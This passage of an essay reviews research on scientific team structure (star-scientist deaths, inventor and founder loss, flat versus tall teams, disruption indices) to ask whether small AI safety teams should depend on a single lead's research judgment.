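| Star was among the best funded (top quarter) | 9% | 7% (all others) |
| Had written ten or more papers with the star | 10% | 7% (one or two papers) |
| Worked at the star's institution | 5% | 9% (all others) |
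| Had trained under the star | 3% | 8% (all others) |

Scientists who worked on the star's own topics lost by far the most. The star's citations seemed to matter more than the star's funding. Co-authors lost no more if the star had recently reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost "an irreplaceable source of ideas". They call their case circumstantial and accept that a star's influence over journal editors could also have played a part.

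Only the difference in the table's first row is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the case is weaker than it looks. Former trainees, who most resemble the staff of a small team, could have lost anywhere from about 8 per cent more than other co-authors to about 20 per cent less. In a separate check, younger scientists lost more than older ones, and the effect faded out about 25 years after a scientist's last degree.

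### Newcomers in the dead scientist's field

The same method can show what happens to a subject when its leading figure dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined 452 deaths, including some after long illnesses. For each paper that a star had supervised in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find other articles on the same subject. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and keywords, but not authors or citations. It found 72 related articles for a 1998 paper from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who studied yeast. They treated each group of related articles as a small field, which gave them 3,076 fields that had lost a star and 31,142 comparison fields that had not.

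After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the field than the comparison fields would predict, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the field's articles before the death, so their decline reduced the total by about 2 per cent, while everyone else's increase added nearly 8 per cent. The net effect roughly matches the measured overall increase of 5.2 per cent, though that estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be close to zero. NIH grants also fell for collaborators and rose for everyone else.

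The extra articles were also unusually influential, judged by how their later citations ranked among all articles of the same year.

| Citation rank of the article | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

Most of these articles came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field before, not from the star's existing rivals. Few of these scientists were new to research. They worked on the field's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the field's earlier articles. Their work rarely overturned the field's accepted views. They published no more in total than before, so the field gained work they would otherwise have done on other subjects.

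This makes the earlier finding about ideas harder to interpret. The co-authors who lost most had worked on the star's own topics, the same ones the newcomers entered. Those co-authors may have lost a source of ideas, protection from competition, or both, and the 2008 results can't separate the two.

### How a dominant scientist keeps others out

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders mostly stayed away by choice, because challenging a famous scientist looked like a poor use of their time. The economists found little sign that stars blocked newcomers by turning down their grant applications and papers. In their last five years of life, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal.

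To support this, they compared fields that had lost a more eminent star with fields that had lost a less eminent one. Outsiders' output rose by 13 per cent where the star's citations were above the median and by 4 per cent where they were below it. When they ranked stars by grant money instead, the figures were 18 per cent and 1 per cent. They treat funding as another measure of eminence, but the 2008 study used a similar measure to represent control over resources, so the gap could also mean that money kept outsiders out.

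The positions held by a star's collaborators may matter more than the star's own. In the fields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by 14 per cent after the star died if few or none of the collaborators had recently sat on NIH panels. Where more of them had, output fell by an estimated 7 per cent, though this group included so few fields that the true figure could easily be positive. Outsiders also moved more readily into fields whose articles covered a looser range of topics. These are only correlations, because fields with well-connected collaborators differ from others in many ways.

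An earlier version of Azoulay and colleagues' paper concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". The gains were largest where the star's work had been losing momentum before the death, which supports that conclusion. The published version draws no policy conclusion. A dominant figure may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions let people build on each other's results. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take risks. The study can't show what a field would have been like without the star's earlier work.

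A group with one lead may discourage challenges in the same way, even if no one silences critics. A capable person who thinks the lead is wrong may choose another subject. The lead would then hear few objections and could easily mistake this for agreement.

### Inventors who lose a partner

Most researchers don't work with a star. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) examines whether losing an ordinary colleague does similar damage. The study linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It matched each one to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, then compared the two groups' co-inventors.

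Eight years after an inventor's death, their co-inventors earned about 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, or some $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations, was down 15 per cent. Inventors who had worked for the same employer but had never shared a patent with the person who died had no such losses, and even patented slightly more. People who had worked with the co-inventors but not with the person who died were also unaffected.

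Most of the harm came from the loss of joint inventions. Survivors' average number of patents fell by about 9 per cent, but by only about 3 per cent when patents shared with the dead inventor are excluded. The harm was largest where the two had worked together recently, for a long time, or on most of the survivor's patents. Jaravel and colleagues argue that partners gradually learn to work together, which makes the partnership more valuable with each project. The survivor would have to start that process again with a new partner.

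The 2008 study of stars, by contrast, found no clear sign that frequent co-authors lost more than occasional ones. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that people can benefit from an exceptional person's ideas without working with them often, whereas ordinary partners need practice working together.

Seniority also mattered. Inventors in the lowest quarter of earnings lost about $6,600 a year when a partner in the highest quarter died, while high earners lost nothing measurable when a low-earning partner died, as one would expect if the junior person depends on the senior one. But inventors also lost between about $2,700 and $7,000 a year when a partner in their own quarter died, so a team of equals is fragile too. Relying on one person's taste puts a team at a disadvantage only to the extent that losing the lead does more harm than losing any other close colleague.

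### Start-ups that lose a founder

Small safety organisations also resemble start-ups, where a founder often decides what everyone works on. About 40 per cent of founders leave before their company goes public, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, and investors often push them out to change the company. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, used founders' early deaths to test whether removing a founder has that effect, and found that start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder, especially in a recession.

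The researchers counted a start-up as changing if it switched industries or moved, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. Rice Business reports that the chance of such a change fell by about 24 per cent, whereas Knowledge at Wharton gives about 50 per cent. The larger figure may refer to recessions, when the effect was stronger. Both measures of change are crude, and changing less often isn't always bad, because some companies should stay where they are.

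Kim and Kim think founders are unusually able to gather the resources and people that a change requires. The effect was weaker for founders with long experience in the company's industry, perhaps because they had been less willing to leave it. Their explanation agrees with Redwood's history, in which the same leaders chose interpretability and later abandoned it. If those leaders had left in 2022, their staff might have continued with the old plan because no one else would have had the authority to stop it.

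This is compatible with the study of scientific fields, which found that fields took a new direction after a star died. Any scientist can start publishing in a field, whereas a company's staff can't change its business without approval. A safety team that loses its lead could therefore get stuck while its subject becomes more open to outsiders.

However, the staff may not stay to continue the old plan. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that more employees leave after a founder dies, especially those who had worked with the founder longest. These are probably the people who best understand what the founder would have done. The effect was also larger in older and bigger start-ups, so a founder's influence on whether staff stay doesn't seem to fade as a company grows.

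Early employees, like founders, can be hard for a young company to replace. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) found in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* that when an employee who joined in the first year dies, employment and revenue stay lower for at least ten years. Losing someone who joined later does little lasting harm. In a young safety organisation, the first engineer or research manager may be nearly as hard to replace as the lead.

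### From medical schools to a team of five

The closest parallel to a small safety team would be a laboratory whose head dies. There seem to be no comparable statistics on the staff of such laboratories, possibly because many of them close. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) requires a written plan for supporting the members of a laboratory left without a head and helping them move to other opportunities. Other scientists have to advise them in the meantime. An earlier version of HHMI's policy called such a laboratory a "closing laboratory".

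The 8 per cent loss therefore probably understates what the staff of a small team would lose. The co-authors in the 2008 study were faculty members, and more than half had led a major NIH grant. They had their own research plans and could continue them right away. Someone hired to carry out a safety team lead's agenda may have no such plan, and is more like the inventors who did most of their work with one partner. Those inventors lost more than the average.

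Most safety leads leave for another job, so they can give notice and still answer questions afterward, as Christiano did for ARC. A successor can then ask why the lead rejected an idea, which avoids much of the harm that a sudden death does. This works only if the lead has time to help and the new employer allows it.

The figures allow a rough estimate of whether the speed a team gains from having one lead makes up for the damage when that lead leaves. Suppose a team of five becomes 11 per cent faster by cutting out negotiations that took a tenth of its time. It gains about 0.56 of one person's yearly output. If the lead leaves and the other four each lose 8 per cent of their output, the team loses 0.32 of a person's output a year, plus the lead's own work. Each year with the lead then offsets about 21 months of the other four's losses, or about 11 months if they each lose 15 per cent, as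 the inventors did by the citation measure.

A team of equals would also suffer part of this loss when a member left, so in that respect the calculation overstates the harm of relying on one person. But it leaves out the worst case, in which the other four no longer know what to work on and the team closes.

Nobody could measure an 8 per cent effect within AI safety. With about 10,000 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues could estimate the loss to within roughly 5 percentage points. With 100 safety researchers, the margin would be about ten times wider, so even the loss of half their output could look like chance. Researchers would probably learn more by interviewing people who stayed after a lead left, particularly if those people had written down beforehand what they thought the team should do next.

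It is harder to say whether safety leads keep newcomers out. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to subjects in which people work alone or in very small groups, where newcomers may face fewer obstacles. A team of five can't dominate a subject as large as interpretability, but it may be nearly the only group working on its own agenda. The people who judge research in AI safety are also closely connected. Christiano sat on Redwood's board, for example, and Shlegeris sits on ARC's. In medicine, such connections seemed to make it harder for outsiders to enter a field after its star died.

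Most of the outsiders who improved the dead scientists' fields already had careers in other fields. AI safety has fewer experienced researchers who could make such a move, so when a lead leaves, it may take much longer for anyone to bring a better idea.

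## Studies of scientific teams with few leaders and with many

Studies of sudden deaths show what colleagues lose when an eminent scientist dies, but not whether an intact team does better work under one leader or several. To answer that question, other researchers have compared large numbers of papers according to how many of their authors led the work.

These studies usually measure a team's structure by its L-ratio, the number of authors who led the research divided by the total number of authors. If one of five authors led, the ratio is 0.2. A team with a ratio below 0.5 counts as tall, and other teams count as flat. Xu, Wu and Evans introduced the measure in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022). This Evans is the sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago, not Owain Evans of Truthful AI.

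Xu and colleagues identified leaders using 89,575 notes in which authors had reported who did what on their paper. Two thirds of the notes came from the journal PLOS ONE. The same people tended to do the conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing, so the researchers classed these activities as leadership. They classed running experiments, collecting data, commenting and similar tasks as support.

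Most papers have no such note, so Xu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate each author's role in 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. Its inputs included how long the author had been publishing, how often other scientists cited them, and how many topics they had worked on.

### Where the ratio can go wrong

About 21 per cent of the authors the network labelled as leaders had reported only supporting work, and it missed about 21 per cent of the real leaders. Its L-ratios correlated at 0.66 with those from the authors' notes, so they captured about 44 per cent of the variation (0.66²). In a team of five, one wrong label changes the ratio by 0.2. Because the network relies partly on seniority, it may classify a professor and four students as a tall team even if the students designed the study.

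Yang, Pei and Wu consider the notes prone to bias. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), they looked instead at the personal shorthand commands that scientists define in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and credited each command in a joint paper to the author who had used it before. In 411,808 papers, first authors concentrated on methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions. This supports the custom of treating the last author as the source of a paper's broader ideas, but the last author could have written the introduction to a project that someone else chose.

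A more basic limitation is that the L-ratio describes one paper at a time. If a lead chose all of a group's projects but left the design and writing to the staff, each paper would look flat even though one person's taste had set the group's direction. The ratio also means different things in teams of different sizes. A ratio of 0.25 means one leader in a team of four but ten in a team of forty, and those ten may have many decisions to negotiate.

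### Flat teams and original work

Xu and colleagues measured novelty by how rarely a paper's topics appear together elsewhere. A paper that linked birdsong to bridge design would score higher than one that linked neurons to synapses. They also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. Flatter teams were more likely to write a paper in the most novel 10 per cent, and their work was more disruptive.

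Papers from tall teams collected more citations in their first ten years, but papers from flat teams collected more after twenty years.

To allow for the possibility that original people prefer flat teams, Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same author. They found that the same person, in a team of the same size, was more likely to produce disruptive work if the team was flatter. This comparison controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between projects. A biologist might join a flat team to explore a strange observation and a tall one to run a drug trial whose methods are already settled. Xu and colleagues say that the causality of these patterns "remains unclear".

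They also counted how many papers each author published in the same year, with any team. Leaders published more when they worked in tall teams, while supporting authors published more when they worked in flat ones. The average author was more productive in flat teams. This is only weak evidence against the idea that one lead makes everybody faster, because papers per author is a poor measure of a team's output. Suppose five people produce four papers in a year. If the lead is an author of all four and each of the others is an author of one, the average is 1.6 papers per person. If all five are authors of every paper, the average is 4, although the group has done the same amount of work.

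Other studies mostly link shared leadership to better results, but the findings differ by field. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) compared 7.7 million teams in five subjects, measuring hierarchy by differences in career age. Among teams with more senior members, it reports higher impact for flat teams in computer science, physics, sociology and library science, but not in art. Computer science is the closest of these to AI safety. However, differences in career age may not show how a team is led, since a team with one professor may still share its decisions.

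In *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied visiting scientists who use large facilities such as X-ray sources, adapting the same method of guessing roles to 273,109 papers. The estimated chance of a novel paper was 35.8 per cent when visitors had no co-author from the facility's staff, 35.9 per cent when staff only supported the work, and 37.9 per cent when staff helped lead it. In the health and life sciences, however, staff support alone was linked to at least as large a gain as shared leadership.

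The two-point gain from shared leadership is modest, and it comes from pairing people who know a scientific problem with people who know a machine. A second leader who thinks much like the first might add less.

### How many people should supply the ideas?

Using a narrower definition of leadership, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *Do more heads imply better performance?*. They counted only "thought leaders", the authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". They used the authors' own notes from 141,550 papers published in PLOS journals between 2007 and 2015, so they didn't have to infer roles with a network.

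One of these papers, from 2012, is about how a wandering spider finds its way home at night. One of its three authors conceived and designed the experiments, but all three helped write the paper. Its share of thought leaders is therefore 0.33, which makes the team tall, while its L-ratio is 1, which makes the same team completely flat.

Zhao and colleagues found that citations over five years rose with the share of thought leaders on a team until that share reached 70 per cent, then fell. The effect is tiny. By their equation, a team of five with three or four thought leaders could expect about 4 per cent more citations than the same team with one or, if all five were thought leaders, about 2 per cent more.

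Zhao and colleagues found that research was less disruptive when more team members shared the idea work. They compared teams with a high share of thought leaders to teams with a low share, matching teams of the same size, field and year that had similar numbers of references and similarly experienced thought leaders.

| Shares compared | Matched pairs | Extra citations with the higher share | Change in disruption rank, out of 100 |
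|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% and up to 50% | 35,063 | 0.5 | −2.4 |
| Above 60% and up to 40% | 21,287 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Above 70% and up to 30% | 10,462 | 0.8 | −3.9 |
| Above 80% and up to 20% | 4,186 | 0.9 | −5.1 |
| Above 90% and up to 10% | 234 | −0.6 | −4.1 |

The average paper had about 20 citations, so the differences in citations are small. The citation differences in the last two rows could also be due to chance, as could the change in disruption in the last row. A team of four can't appear in those two rows, because one thought leader in four is 25 per cent. But Zhao and colleagues also looked at each team size from two to ten separately, and at every size, teams with more thought leaders had less disruptive papers.

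This is the best statistical support for concentrated taste, because conceiving and designing a study is much closer to research taste than helping to write it up. It is not proof, because the projects may differ from the start. One person's unexpected observation may lead to a disruptive paper with one thought leader, while a planned collaboration between specialists may have several leaders and be less surprising.

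### Why the answers conflict

Both groups of researchers allowed for team size, so it can't easily explain their conflicting findings on disruption. A more plausible explanation is that they defined leaders differently. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, point out that flatter teams look more disruptive when leadership includes managing and writing, and less disruptive when it means only conceiving and designing. Both findings could be true if teams work best when one or two people supply the idea and many interpret and write up the results. Nobody seems to have tested that combination directly.

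The samples differ too. Xu and colleagues covered science as a whole, while about three quarters of the papers in the thought-leader study were in clinical medicine or biomedical research. The papers in that study were also fairly recent, and disruption can take a long time to appear.

In a related study of team size, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found that larger teams' papers looked more disruptive after five years of citations but less disruptive after ten or more. They think small teams' work often takes a decade or longer to gain recognition. If work from teams with many thought leaders is also slow to gain recognition, Zhao and colleagues may have measured it too early.

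There is also a problem with how researchers calculate disruption. The standard index is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* counts later papers that cite the discovery but nothing on its reference list, *b* counts those that cite both, and *c* counts those that cite something on the list but not the discovery. If *a* is 10, *b* is 5 and *c* is 35, *D* is 5/50, or 0.1. Suppose the authors had added several well-known references. Two of the ten papers in *a* might also have cited one of these, which would move them to *b*, and another 50 papers might have cited only the new references, which would raise *c* to 85. The index would then be (8 − 7)/100, or 0.01, although the discovery was the same.

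Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, show that this matters in practice because larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar numbers, the larger teams scored as more disruptive, even when citations were counted over thirty years. They also devised an index that considers one reference at a time. It rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and separated prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the standard index did.

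However, the argument over team size is not quite over, because their new index may partly measure fame. A paper with far more citations than any of its references will usually score high on the index, whether or not it replaced them, and prize-winning papers tend to have many citations.

Huang and Xie's criticism could apply to the L-ratio results, although they didn't study how many authors led each paper. Xu and colleagues allowed for team size, grants and career age, but their listed controls don't include the number of references, which Zhao and colleagues matched for. If tall teams cite more papers than flat teams of the same size, part of the flat teams' advantage in disruption could be an artefact.

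Xu and colleagues' result for novelty avoids this problem because it is based on a paper's topics rather than later citations. But novelty isn't a substitute for disruption. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found that unusual combinations of ideas were negatively correlated with disruption across 49 million works. A team that is good at one may well be bad at the other, so calling a team "innovative" isn't specific enough to determine whether it needs one lead or several.

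### Tall teams in East Asia

Liu and colleagues also measured how common tall teams are by applying the L-ratio to the authors' own notes for 150,817 papers from PLOS journals and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

| Country | Papers from tall teams |
|---|---|
| China | 45.0% |
| South Korea | 39.7% |
| Japan | 36.2% |
| Italy | 32.0% |
| France | 26.0% |
| United States | 19.9% |
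| Average without the three East Asian countries | 20.6% |

Team size explains little of the gap, although East Asian teams are often larger. Their L-ratios were on average 0.20 lower than those of teams in other countries, and 0.17 lower after Liu and colleagues adjusted for team size. Either of two other factors could explain most of the rest: how far people in a country accept unequal power, or whether its main funder of basic science supports tall teams. The three East Asian countries score high on both, so the data can't separate the effects of the two factors. The result held when Liu and colleagues used the narrower definition of a leader.

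Researchers suggest that the large number of tall teams in East Asia may limit innovation there, but they measured only how common such teams are, not the quality of their work. Their finding shows that scientists don't organise their teams purely by what works best, so comparisons of tall and flat teams may also reflect differences between countries and funders.

The study also raises doubts about the L-ratio itself. Xu and colleagues reported an average of 0.43 for PLOS ONE, but Zhao and colleagues found an average share of 0.54 across PLOS journals when they counted only the people who conceived and designed the experiments. The L-ratio should be higher than that share because it counts those people and others. Liu and colleagues' figures also imply an average L-ratio of at least 0.52 outside East Asia. Giving more weight to large teams would explain part of the difference, but the researchers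 may also be interpreting the same kind of note differently.

### Researchers who don't follow a star

Other studies examine what happens to people who take their ideas from a leading scientist. Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023), in *Don't follow the leader*, examined 250,628 abstracts from the journals of the American Physical Society. They identified 303 "superstars" among 292,394 authors, using a measure that combines how much a scientist publishes with how often others cite that work. They then grouped other physicists by how often each one cited a superstar.

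The 10 per cent of physicists who cited a superstar most received about 40 per cent more citations per paper than the 50 per cent who did so least. Their papers were also about 8 per cent more similar to each other. When Kelty and colleagues excluded papers written with superstars, physicists who cited superstars more often introduced fewer new combinations of terms. The published version, *The innovation trade-off* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2025), also reports that physicists with strong connections to superstars produced less disruptive work.

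The 2023 version also followed two groups of researchers from the start of their careers. One had written at least half of their early papers with a superstar. The other had neither worked with superstars nor cited them, and was in the top tenth for innovation. The second group stayed more innovative and published more once Kelty and colleagues excluded papers written with superstars. But Kelty and colleagues had chosen the second group for its innovation, so it isn't surprising that it stayed more innovative. Excluding papers written with superstars also removes much of the first group's work and little or none of the second's.

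Citing a famous physicist is also different from working in a team of five. The study gives some reason to worry that people who build on one person's ideas will produce similar work, but it doesn't show that they would have been more original without the star. The worry fits the finding that outsiders brought newer ideas into medical fields after a star died. The superstar physicists introduced about ten times as many new combinations as other physicists, partly because they published more. A lab that gave such a person control might gain more from the lead's originality than it lost through less original work by the staff.

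### What counts most against one lead

None of these studies measured how long a team took to get from an idea to a result, so they don't test whether having one lead makes a team faster. They test the quality of the work, which matters just as much.

The strongest evidence against relying on one person's research judgment is that the same scientists did more disruptive work in flatter teams of the same size. This is harder to dismiss than a simple comparison of hierarchical and flat teams, where better scientists may have chosen the flat ones. If the team's structure is the cause, a lead who keeps all the important decisions is wasting some of the staff's originality.

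Defenders of a strong lead can argue that the kind of project determined both the team's structure and its originality. They can also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found less disruption when more people shared the idea work. Finally, they can point to the problems with the disruption index, but these also weaken Zhao and colleagues' finding, which relied on the same index.

Tall teams had more influence in the first ten years, and someone who expects dangerous AI within that time may care little about citations after twenty years. This is a reasonable argument for tall teams in work on present models. It is weaker for a long theoretical programme such as MIRI's, whose leads needed an original idea more than quick recognition.

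The best defence of teams with one lead is that they can still be flat by Xu and colleagues' definition. At Truthful AI, Owain Evans seems to set the broad programme while his collaborators design experiments, interpret odd results and write papers. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest giving junior scientists leading roles without changing who is on the team. Their evidence therefore counts against a lead who makes the tactical decisions as well as the strategic ones, but has much less bearing on a lead who only chooses the problems.

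A better test would follow standing groups of three to nine people across many projects. For each project, the organizers would record who proposed the question, who designed the experiments, and the dates of the proposal and the first clear result. Outside researchers could later judge the results without knowing which groups had a single lead. The organizers could then compare speed and quality separately, and distinguish the effect of one person choosing the direction from the effect of how many people did the thinking afterwards.
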